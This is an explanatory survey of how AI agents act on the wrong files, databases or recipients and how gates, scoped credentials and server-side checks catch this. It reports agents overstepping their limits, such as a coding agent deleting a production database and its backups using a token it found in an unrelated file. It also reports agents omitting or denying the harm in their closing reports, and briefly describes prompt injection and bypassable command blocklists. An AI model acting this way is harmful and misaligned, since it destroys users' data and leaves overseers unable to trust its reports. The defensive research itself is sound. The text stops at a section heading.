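# Detecting misdirected actions by AI agents on tools, files and memory

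## How an agent's action reaches the wrong object

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling software tools, which do things like send an email, edit a file or query a database, and reading the results. A misdirected action is one that reaches an object or environment other than the intended one. The operation may be correct, as when a well-written email goes to the wrong Alex, or a clean-up script runs as designed on the live database instead of the test copy. Detection methods compare what an action reaches with what the user meant. They do this at different points, because several steps lie between a user's words and a change in someone's data.

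### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, written by the company's founder, Crane, described the sequence the next day. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of cloud storage) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. This required an API token, a string of characters that proves a program's right to make a request. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and had not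 known it could do anything else. In nine seconds, by Crane's account, a single request with the token and the volume's identifier deleted the production data and Railway's backups of that volume.

Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's request carried a valid token, so Railway's interface treated it like a request from any deployment script. Railway offered narrower tokens, some limited to a single project or environment, but this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The older endpoint the agent called had no such delay, though Railway has since added one.

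Published accounts differ on how much data PocketOS lost, but the data was very probably restored after about two days in which PocketOS's customers had to work without their recent records. Crane's first post, written more than 30 hours after the deletion, said the newest usable backup was three months old and described staff rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Consistent with this post, Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, counted the months in between as permanently lost, and Techzine reported an incomplete recovery. Later statements reported that the data had been recovered. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway keeps separate off-site backups against disasters, and that the customer had all its data again. By 30 April, Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire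 database*, had confirmation from Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who each said that the restoration took about 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the data as restored "apparently in full".

It is less clear why the agent picked that volume. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only, and that it had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's identifier. Crane called this a confession, but it is weak evidence because the agent wrote it after the event and nothing ties it to what produced the earlier call. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt publicly reported agent failures as offline simulations and compared the agents' closing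 messages with the actual state of the files and databases. Agents built on Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and those built on GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. In the PocketOS case, the request named a production volume and nobody had asked for a deletion; neither fact depends on the agent's account. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explained how the production volume's identifier got into the request.

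### From a request to an effect

An agent works in a simple loop. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "email Alex about the launch".

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a text. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool.
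2. From this text the model generates a tool call, which names an operation and fills in its arguments: here an email tool, with an address, a subject line and a body.
3. The harness reads the call and runs it, with whatever credentials it holds.
4. The email service looks up the address and delivers the message to the mailbox behind it.
5. The service returns a result, such as a notice that the message has gone out. The harness adds the result to the text, and the model generates either another call or a closing message to the user.

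Agents differ in how long they run. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the model gave one action per turn, and the harness capped sessions at 10 to 26 turns. The median session lasted 3 to 12 turns, depending on the model.

The model handles only text, so it can refer to Alex's mailbox or a storage volume only by a string of characters. This matters for misdirection because other software matches the string to an actual object, at a time and in a setting that the model may have little information about. The result in step 5 is also text, and "message sent" looks the same whichever Alex received the message.

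### Where the link can break

People refer to things loosely. An organisation may employ three people named Alex, "the launch doc" may exist in four versions, and "tomorrow's sync" may fit two meetings. The agent has to turn the phrase into an address or a record number, and a plausible choice can be wrong. The PocketOS case was different because Crane had not referred to any volume. The agent decided on its own to delete something and chose what to delete.

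An identifier that looks right can lead to an unexpected place. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent given the ordinary task of taking a screenshot and saving it at the location specified in a configuration file. That location began with "../", which means "go up to the parent folder" in a file path. Version 0.0.48 of the screenshot tool followed the path and wrote the file outside the intended folder, while version 0.0.49 rejects the same path before writing anything. The tool's result did not show that the file was misplaced, so a monitor that read only the agent's transcript would have missed it. The investigators confirmed the misplaced file by inspecting the file system.

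Apple's iCloud service can move files off a computer and leave zero-byte placeholders under the same names. While reorganising a user's documents, Anthropic's desktop agent Cowork copied such placeholders and then deleted the originals. Every file name in its commands was correct. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, two released coding products, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, each repeated the deletion in all three of their sessions. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not cause the loss.

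**From object to environment.** In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a software business community, during a code freeze (a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything). Reports blamed a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. Wang and colleagues turned this into a controlled experiment. They built a small software project in which the test suite recreates a table in the shared database, so that an agent which fixes a bug and then runs the tests, as any developer would, wipes 1,206 production records. They also built a matched control, identical except that the tests use a temporary database. Agents on current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. (The same two shipped products did better here. They asked for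 permission instead, and lost nothing in six sessions.)

The command in that experiment was `make test`. It has no argument that names a database, so a check that inspects each call's arguments would have no database name to inspect. To recognize the target, the agent would have needed to connect the command with a line in the project's documentation about which environments share a database. PocketOS's agent had an identifier in its call but, if its own explanation is accurate, made a similar mistake by not checking its assumption about which environment the identifier belonged to.

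**From stored data to the task that later reads it.** Agents use notes, saved results, configuration files and conversation summaries that they or others stored earlier. Each was valid for some purpose at some time, but it may not be valid for the later task. In the PocketOS incident, an agent working on an unrelated task picked up a token that Crane had stored for managing domains. Another incident in the catalogue of Wang and colleagues involves Terraform, a program that manages cloud servers and keeps a state file listing the resources under its control. An agent ran the command to destroy those resources while an old state file was in place. Summaries can also leave out instructions. An assistant called OpenClaw, whose user had told it only to suggest deletions, lost that instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation to save space, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

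These breaks can occur together, as at least two did in the PocketOS case, which makes it hard to assign a single cause. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses the deletion as an insurable loss, attributes the failure of control to two layers outside the model: the agent could reach a token with very broad rights, and Railway's storage design exposed the production data and its backups to the same call.

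### Wrong target, wrong tool, wrong goal

Misdirected actions are easy to confuse with other failures that do similar damage, such as choosing the wrong tool. Suresh Babu and Indukuri separate the two. If a user asks an agent to move a meeting and it moves a different one, it has chosen the right operation but applied it to the wrong target, which they call an entity binding failure. Deleting the meeting instead would be a wrong-tool error. They tested five models on 60 tasks involving emails, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. None of their methods produced a wrong-tool error, but those that went straight to action acted on the wrong person or record in 24 to 26% of runs. An evaluation that checked only tool choice would have missed these errors. Because they wrote the tasks to contain easily confused targets, the figure does not estimate how often this happens in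 an ordinary office.

Misdirection is different from pursuing a harmful goal. Wang and colleagues use a separate label, goal overreach, for agents that leave the scope of their task, tamper with tests or break out of a sandbox. In most of the wrong-target cases, the agent was doing what its task asked, so a monitor that looks for bad intentions would have found none. The PocketOS deletion involved both overreach and misdirection. Removing a volume that nobody had asked to remove would have been overreach even if the volume had held only test data, but the production data was lost because the action was misdirected.

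The command alone also does not show whether an action reached the wrong object. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents ran without approval prompts and with credentials that gave them access to production. During debugging, two agents issued commands to drop database tables on production systems. The targets were temporary scratch tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, and a review found both actions authorised and harmless. This is a single anonymised case, and the account gives no rate, but it shows why a detector needs information about the intended target. A rule that flags every destructive command on production would have raised two false alarms here and missed the misaddressed email.

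Then there is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening system to approve it. Injected text can certainly cause misdirection, for instance by supplying the attacker's address as the recipient of a report. It is one cause among several, and in the record of actual harm it is a rare one. Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and found 199 eligible for study. Sorted by how the incident came to light, they look very different:

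| | Harm in real use | Attacks that researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 72 | 89 |
| With no attacker | 62 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 76 |

A wrong target was the most common cause of real harm, accounting for 23 of the 72 cases, followed by high-impact actions that nobody had to confirm, with 21. The catalogue's "wrong target" label is somewhat broader than misdirection as defined here, because it also covers wrong amounts and units. In one such case, an agent holding a cryptocurrency wallet gave away about $441,000 after a mix-up of units. The catalogue also depends on what people choose to report, and language models assigned the labels. When another model relabelled the 72 cases without seeing the first labels, it agreed on the cause in 55. The gap between 62 and 2 would remain even if a fair number of the labels were wrong.

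Filters against prompt injection search for planted instructions, which a shared database or an outdated state file does not contain. A model that resists hostile text well can therefore still delete the wrong thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 0 of 138 simulated sessions that contained untrusted instructions, but in 26% of the sessions without an attacker.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

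For about half a century, computer security has dealt with programs that act on the wrong object. Two of the field's older ideas explain why the systems around an agent so rarely reject a misdirected action.

One cause is ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) define in *Capability Myths Demolished* as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name, without presenting a credential for that particular file, and the system checks only whether the program's user is allowed to open it. If the program gives the wrong name, and the user is allowed to open that file too, the request succeeds without an error.

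The PocketOS agent did attach a token to its request, but the token gave access to everything in the account. The choice of target therefore depended entirely on the volume's identifier, and Railway's interface had no information to distinguish an intended volume from an unintended one. In practice, the agent had ambient authority over everything PocketOS kept on Railway.

The other idea is the confused deputy, a program that uses its own rights on the wrong object while acting for someone else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) takes the name from an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also stored statistics on its own use in a system directory, so Tymshare's engineers had given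 it the right to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had rights to the directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy's analysis of the obvious repairs still reads well. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to want those. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to extend the list with each new one. The rules for opening a file eventually grew to fourteen logical operators, and each added permission opened holes in programs that had been safe, while each added restriction broke programs that had been legitimate. Hardy put the root of the trouble in the compiler's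 two sources of authority, the customer and the system, which it had no way to keep apart. When it wrote the debugging file it should have been using the customer's rights, and it could not express that. (Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a single unforgeable reference that both names a file and grants the right to write to it.)

An agent is in the same position as the compiler but answers to more parties. It works for a user, follows a developer's instructions, uses access tokens that somebody left on a disk, and reads emails and web pages written by strangers. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C argues that the classic confused deputy can be cured, but that with language models designers can only reduce the risk, chiefly by using conventional software to limit what the system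 can do, whatever the model generates.

PocketOS's agent was not a confused deputy as Miller and colleagues define one, because nobody manipulated it. Its error came from a mistaken inference rather than from a customer's trick. The requests still look alike to the receiving system, because in both cases a properly authorised program requests a permitted operation on an object that exists.

### Five views on where the check belongs

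If the receiving system cannot tell, the check has to draw on information from somewhere else. Five views differ on where:

- The target should be settled before acting, so that a call goes ahead only when the user's phrase has picked out one object, and otherwise the agent asks.
- Software should fix the address, giving the agent only references and credentials that lead to the objects and environment of its task.
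- The origin of each argument should be traced, because an address from the user's own contacts and one from a stranger's web page may be equally well formed and deserve different treatment.
- Effects should be checked and kept reversible, since what changed is often easier to establish than what the agent was about to change.
- The model should recognise the wrong environment for itself, from the signs in what it reads, and stop.

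The views can be combined. A company could have its agent ask which Alex the user means, give it a token that covers only the staging project, and hold every deletion for 48 hours. The views differ on how much to leave to the model's judgement, how much delay and how many wrongly blocked actions to accept from a check, and how well the check works when the same agent behaves differently from one run to the next.

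## The view that the target should be settled before acting

Usually nobody sees an agent turn "Alex" into an email address. Suresh Babu and Indukuri place the deciding check at that step. Once a call contains a valid address, little in the call shows that the address was a guess. The agent could have avoided guessing by asking the user which Alex they meant, a question they could have answered in a word.

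*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small case of this kind from a benchmark. A user asks an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist but leaves out the company's name. The agent assumes the user means Apple, looks up the ticker symbol and adds it. When the user then names Zeta Corp, the agent adds that too but doesn't remove Apple.

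On this view, most misdirected actions begin when an agent guesses the target without saying so. In Suresh Babu and Indukuri's test, blocking calls with unresolved targets eliminated every wrong-target action but also cut completed work by more than half.

### Right tool, wrong target

Suresh Babu and Indukuri define the entity binding failure formally. Let $a$ be an action the agent carries out, $t(a)$ the tool it calls and $\hat{e}(a)$ the object it acts on. Let $t^*$ and $e^*$ be the tool and the object that the user meant. The action has tool correctness if $t(a) = t^*$ and entity correctness if $\hat{e}(a) = e^*$. An entity binding failure is an action with the first property and without the second:

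$$t(a) = t^* \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{e}(a) \neq e^*$$

If an action has several targets, one wrong target is enough. Sending the right Alex the wrong launch document is a failure.

A phrase is ambiguous if more than one object remains plausible after the agent has considered the request and the available records. Sometimes the agent can narrow the candidates to one only by asking the user. Suresh Babu and Indukuri call these cases truly ambiguous, and they count any action on a specific object as wrong, even a lucky guess.

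### How the gate works

Their entity-aware gate sits between the model's choice of a tool and the execution of the call.

1. Each tool has a list of entity preconditions, which are the kinds of object it needs. An email tool must have a person as recipient. A thread to reply to and a document to attach are optional.
2. For each phrase in the request, the gate retrieves candidates from contacts, recent threads, calendars and similar records. The search should include too much rather than too little, because later steps can only choose among what it finds.
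3. Each candidate receives a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the phrase. A language model, a search system or a set of rules can supply the scores.
4. The gate treats the phrase as resolved only if the best candidate meets two conditions. Its score must exceed a threshold $\tau$, and its lead over the runner-up must exceed a margin $\delta$. The threshold stops weak matches and the margin stops near-ties.
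5. The gate records the evidence for the match, such as an email address, a document's owner or a recent conversation. (Tracing where values come from is also a method in its own right, which a later section covers.)
6. If every required phrase is resolved, the call runs. Otherwise the agent asks a question that names the remaining candidates and what distinguishes them.

One example is the request "email Alex about the launch", with a threshold of 0.80 and a margin of 0.15. These numbers and the scores below are invented for illustration.

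| Candidate | Score from the request and the directory | Score after finding yesterday's thread |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Chen, launch team | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Alex Kumar, customer success | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Alex Ortiz, contractor | 0.22 | 0.10 |

With the directory alone, Chen passes the threshold but leads Kumar by only 0.08, so the gate blocks the email and the agent asks whether the user means Chen from the launch team or Kumar from customer success. If the search also finds a thread from yesterday in which the user and Chen discussed the launch, Chen's lead grows to 0.53 and the agent sends the email without asking. If Chen had scored 0.60 and everyone else close to zero, the gate would still have blocked the email despite the large lead, because the match itself was weak.

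Both conditions test the scores, which can be wrong. If the user meant a fourth Alex whom the search missed, Chen could still pass both conditions and receive the email.

### The 1,800 runs

The test covered 60 tasks and five models, giving 300 runs for each of six methods. Four methods had to act. One called tools directly, two first narrowed the list of available tools, and one gave the model a list of retrieved candidates. The other two could defer by asking or holding back. They were the confidence gate and a stricter version that combined tool filtering with a required evidence record.

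| Method | Task success | Wrong target | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Tools filtered by meaning | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Tools filtered by cause and effect | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| Candidate retrieval | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with evidence record | 26.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% |

The last column, labelled "ambiguity detection", is in every row exactly what remains after the successes and the wrong targets, so in effect it is the share of runs in which the agent did not act. Candidate retrieval did not change the error rate, which suggests that the models had enough information about the alternatives but picked one anyway.

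The errors came from a few kinds of task:

| Type of ambiguity | Wrong targets under direct execution |
|---|---|
| Temporal (which meeting or date) | 100% |
| Truly ambiguous | 100% |
| Same or similar names | 20% |
| Same name in several systems | 20% |
| Document versions, customer accounts, near-duplicates | 0% |
| Unambiguous | 0% |

The percentages imply that eight temporal tasks and five truly ambiguous ones produced 65 of the 78 wrong-target runs under direct execution. The headline figure of 26% therefore comes mostly from 13 of the 60 tasks. In a typical temporal error, the agent rescheduled an internal launch meeting instead of the launch event the user meant. Direct execution could not be right on the five truly ambiguous tasks, because it had to act and any action counted as wrong.

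### What the zero cost

Direct execution completed 222 of its 300 runs correctly, and the confidence gate completed 95. The same models did the same tasks under both methods, so the gate must have blocked at least 127 actions that the models got right without it, but it also prevented 78 wrong ones.

Few of the gate's deferrals were unavoidable. The "safe success" score counts a deferral as correct if the task was truly ambiguous, and it exceeds task success by 8.3 percentage points, or 25 runs. In the other 180 deferrals, the request and the records together identified one object. Suresh Babu and Indukuri still report an over-clarification rate of 0%, because their definition counts only questions about tasks labelled unambiguous. If the records make clear which Alex the user means, a needless question does not count because the task is still labelled "name collision".

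Suresh Babu and Indukuri reply that the gate trades completion for safety, and that a deferral is often preferable to a silent mistake when the action is deleting a document, cancelling a meeting or writing to someone outside the company. They also warn against reading the results as a ranking, since some methods had to act and others did not. Their defence is reasonable for actions that nobody can undo, but weaker for reading a file or drafting a reply. The gate has no rule for telling these apart, because they use the risk level assigned to each action to weight errors and not to set the thresholds. The test also covered single steps and ended once the question was asked, so it does not show how many of the deferred tasks would have been completed after an answer.

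Suresh Babu and Indukuri also did not tune any thresholds in the experiment. They implemented the gate through prompts that told the model to compare candidates, without a separately calibrated score. A better gate might defer much less.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) offers some evidence that it could. The paper's runtime checkpoint bases its conditions on the tool's requirements instead of the model's general confidence. For "give Sarah a bonus", a payroll tool needs an employee identifier, an amount and a reason, so the agent asks for exactly those. Across 144 scenarios and seven model families, the checkpoint blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions and remained usable in 75 to 92% of authorised scenarios. Operators can adjust the balance between safety and usability. The checkpoint let through roughly one hazard in ten and the gate none, though the scenarios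 differ too much for a direct comparison. Checking for missing fields is also not enough by itself, because the check won't catch a model that has already filled in the wrong Sarah's employee number.

### Whether agents ask when they should

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied unclear targets in software operations, such as deleting old branches or restarting services. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 tasks and kept the system, the tools and the correct action the same. When the instruction replaced the target's unique full name with a phrase such as "the old one", the share of runs that hit a wrong target, among those in which agents acted, rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Making the intended action vaguer raised that share less, from 31.9% to 50.4%. These results support the view's emphasis on the target, although a full name did not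 prevent every error.

Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but the stakes hardly changed their behavior. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or production ones. The harness, which is the software around the model, also affected how often they asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on whether the harness gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user.

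An answer can be worth a great deal. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, simulated nine everyday apps and a user who held back some information. Asked to "return the shirt I bought last week", for example, an agent finds several shirts. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of the 516 tasks, and 78.1% when the experimenters gave it what the user knew. (Some of the tasks required an agent to report that a goal was impossible or to seek approval, so the gain is not all about identifying targets.)

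In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could often recognise an ambiguous question when told to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification when told to answer it. Giving them retrieved background made them ask even less. The paper tested question answering rather than actions, but the pattern fits the failure of candidate retrieval in the 1,800 runs. It also suggests that a gate can help, without adding any knowledge, by making the model state a judgement that would otherwise not affect what it does.

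A test that counts only wrong actions favours an agent that always asks, and one that counts only completed tasks favours an agent that never asks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, which makes acting right in one and wrong in the other. An agent scores only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always refusing earns zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On pairs about ambiguous actions it got 33.3%, while the best model on those pairs, GLM-5, got 53.3%. Suresh Babu and Indukuri's test had no such pairs, but its results can be split in a similar way. The confidence gate handled all 25 truly ambiguous runs correctly, but only 95 of the other 275.

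Newer models still often fail to ask about missing details. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unsaid. On information tasks with such omissions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other agent exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions asked by all the agents, 24% were about something the user had omitted and 53% about something the user had already stated. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details that an agent could find in the user's history from those it could learn only by asking. The highest recall on the second kind was 44.3%.

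This judgement seems to be trainable. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores questions on precision (the share that were needed) and recall (the share of the gaps they covered). Reinforcement learning on the combined score improved the timing of a 32-billion-parameter model's requests for help.

### What a question costs

The 1,800 runs did not measure how much of a burden too many questions place on users. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this with eight models and simulated customers. Its formula scores each question as one unit of burden, plus up to one more for being hard to read and up to one more for not being worth asking. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Of their answers that expressed a preference, 75% rated the higher-scoring conversation as more tiring. Question length predicted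 their choices little better than chance, but whether the questions were worth asking predicted them almost as well as the full formula. By this measure, the gate's 180 questions about resolvable requests are the more burdensome kind.

Limiting agents to one, two or three questions per task reduced the burden on users by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively. The agents kept 86 to 94% of their total task score, but this overstates how well they did under the limits, because many tasks needed no question. They kept only 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that came from asking. Better questions helped more than additional ones. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

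A fixed threshold doesn't account for these consequences. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that the model assign probabilities to the things the user might mean, simulate the possible answers to a question, and estimate how much better it could act after hearing them. The agent asks if the expected improvement exceeds the loss from interrupting. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that there is a 20% chance the user means Kumar, that emailing the wrong Alex is a loss of 50 units, and that asking a question is a loss of 5. Guessing then has an expected loss of 10, so the agent should ask. If the task is only to prepare a draft, and a wrong draft is a loss of 1 unit, guessing has an expected loss of 0.2 and the agent should go ahead. The gate would apply the same margin in both cases.

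The method depends on how well the model estimates those probabilities, and early results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method and compared it with a plain limit on the number of questions, using three GPT models. At the same limit, the adapted method chose less valuable questions and earned 4.6 fewer points for the same burden on the user.

When one person oversees several agents, the agents' questions also compete with each other. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search old records for a missing detail, ask the person, or continue with other parts of the task. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If the records have an even chance of containing the answer, and each search has an even chance of finding it when it is there, the chance of success falls from 25% on the first search to 17% on the second and 10%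 on the third. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, since the answer may arrive while it works. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy that accounted for how tasks delay each other had an average penalty 18 to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that a successful search always returns the right answer, but in the temporal tasks above, agents found a plausible meeting in the records that was the wrong one.

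### Keeping the target settled

An agent may identify the right object and then lose track of it. A follow-up study, *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026), gave eight models multi-step tasks in which later instructions referred to the target only as "it" or "that account". In the 128 runs with at least three scored actions, the wrong-target rate rose from 3% in the first two actions to 28% in the third.

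Locking in the first match and reusing it kept the error rate below 9%, but it makes an early mistake permanent. If the agent takes "Northwind Global" to be Northwind Labs, it adds a note to the wrong account, changes the wrong renewal date and emails the wrong owner. To measure this effect, the researchers planted a wrong match at the start of each task. Agents without any defence then took 907 wrong actions, and agents with the lock took 2,746. The researchers acknowledge that some of this increase was inevitable, because the lock is designed to reuse the first match and they had planted a wrong one.

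Rechecking the target before each action worked better. A small second model saw only the user's original phrase and the list of candidates, and its choice replaced the agent's if they differed. Wrong actions fell to 189, but the number of steps with an unnecessary request for clarification again rose, from 743 to 2,056.

All these methods start from a phrase that needs resolving, but the SaaStr and PocketOS incidents involved no such phrase. Ji and colleagues treat the PocketOS deletion as a case of underspecified instructions, because the request did not confine the agent to staging. Read literally, Suresh Babu and Indukuri's rule would have allowed that deletion, because the tool needed a volume, the agent supplied one, and the request contained no ambiguous phrase about volumes. To stop it, the gate would also have to require that every target correspond to something the user had asked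 for.

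## The view that software should fix the address

Railway offered tokens that covered only one environment. If the token that the PocketOS agent found had covered only staging, Railway's interface would have rejected the request to delete a production volume, whatever the agent had assumed about the volume's identifier, and nobody would have had to ask or answer a question. On this view, ordinary code, including the harness, the credentials it holds and the service that receives the call, should determine which objects a call can reach. The model still chooses what to do, but it can act only on objects that belong to its task.

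The argument for using code rather than instructions rests on three requirements that James Anderson set in 1972 for a reference monitor, the computer security mechanism that checks access to a resource. Every access must pass through the monitor, the program it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be simple enough to show that it works. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies these requirements to agents and concludes that a rule in the prompt, such as an instruction to stay in one directory, meets none of them. The model may not follow the rule, other text in its input can override the rule, and nobody can verify in advance what effect the rule will have.

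### Capabilities and scoped credentials

A capability, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, names an object and grants the right to act on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) stresses that the holder of a capability can derive a weaker one to pass on, but never a stronger one. An agent with full access to a folder could give a helper agent permission to read one file in it, and the helper could not turn that into permission to delete the folder.

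Capabilities limit the damage from a wrong guess. An account-wide token works with any volume identifier the model writes. With capabilities, the harness would give the agent a short list of references when the task starts, perhaps one for the staging database and one for its volume. A production volume would not be on the list, so the storage service would reject any reference to it that the model wrote. The model could still pick the wrong object from the list.

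*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that each capability state the resource, the allowed operation, any limits on values, an expiry date, whether the holder may pass it on, and what approval it requires. Crane created the PocketOS token to manage web domains. If it had allowed only that, the agent could not have used it to delete a volume.

The token was also left over from other work. PORTICO, a design that Rashidi (2026) describes in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, issues time-limited tokens for each subtask and withdraws them when the subtask ends. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes holding credentials in a separate secure module, so that no private key appears in the text the model reads. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, checks each operation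 as it occurs and allows it only if the configured permissions, the agent's capabilities and the limits of the current task all permit it.

The case for capabilities still rests mostly on arguments about design. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of agents' actions and found that researchers almost never compare capability designs with sandboxes on a shared benchmark. Every enforcement mechanism in the survey also relies on the policy writer to mean well and get the policy right, but in the PocketOS case, the person who created the token did not know what it allowed.

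There is better evidence against the most common alternative, listing what an agent must not do. Rashidi reports a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, of which between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the method. Hardy's colleagues had the same problem with their growing set of rules for opening files.

### Paths, links and changed files

Coding agents mostly refer to files by path, but a path that begins with the project's name can end outside the project. It may lead out of a folder with "../" or pass through a symbolic link, which is an entry in one folder that points to something in another.

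The harness that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* has a guard against this. It follows every link and every "../" to find the real location, then rejects anything outside the project's root folder. It has to find the real location first, because a guard that checked only the text of the path would accept the link. The corrected screenshot tool described earlier applies the same principle.

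A second check catches files that are in the right place but have changed. The harness refuses to edit or overwrite a file that the agent has not read in the current session. It also compares content hashes, which are short strings computed from a file's entire contents and in practice differ whenever the contents do. If the current hash doesn't match the one from the agent's last reading, someone else has changed the file. A third check sorts each action into allow, ask or deny.

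These checks add little overhead and need no judgement from the model. The number of errors they prevent is unknown, because Fan and colleagues kept them on throughout and studied other parts of the harness. The path guard also enforces only the project boundary, so it does not stop an agent from editing the wrong file inside the project.

### Comparing the call with the request

A finer check compares each call with the particular request behind it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, have the model fill in a form about each proposed action, which a server then compares with its own records:

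1. The server holds a record of what the user's request permits, along with the current policy and its own description of each tool.
2. The model proposes a call. On the form, it states the tool, the operation, the resource, the expected effect and the risk.
3. The server compares the form with the actual call and with its own records. It gives the model's reasons no weight.
4. If the form contradicts a critical fact, such as which resource the request covers, the server denies the call. If evidence is missing or the action is high-risk, the call becomes a draft for a person to review. The server allows it only if everything matches.

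The server also applies its ordinary access controls and follows whichever result is strictest, so a persuasive explanation can never expand what the agent is allowed to do.

Amounts have to satisfy a chain of inequalities. If $b(x)$ is the amount in the call, $b(e)$ the amount on the form and $b(C)$ the most that the user's request permits, the server requires

$$b(x) \le b(e) \le b(C)$$

Suppose the user permits an export of up to 100 records and the model enters a maximum of 60 on the form. A call for 50 records passes, but a call for 80 fails because the model described its own action wrongly, even though the user would have permitted it. If the model enters 500 on the form, the check fails whatever the call contains.

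Zhu and Wang tested this on 136 invented scenarios, 96 of which contained a contradiction that should have led the server to deny the call. A system that accepted any written justification allowed 62.5% of the 96. Requiring a correctly completed form reduced the share to 57.3%, and comparing the form with the call reduced it to 36.5%. The full comparison, which included the record of the user's request, allowed none.

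Zhu and Wang took the expected answers from the program's own rules, so that zero shows that the program follows those rules. The server never carried out an action in these tests. A further test used 12 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks. Simpler controls already sent all 12 attacks to human review, and the full comparison changed these reviews to denials.

How well the form works also depends on the model. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B led the server to the expected decision in all 24 of their first attempts, but the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano 30B did so in only 7. A deployment with such a model would send many legitimate actions to review.

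### A conditional write

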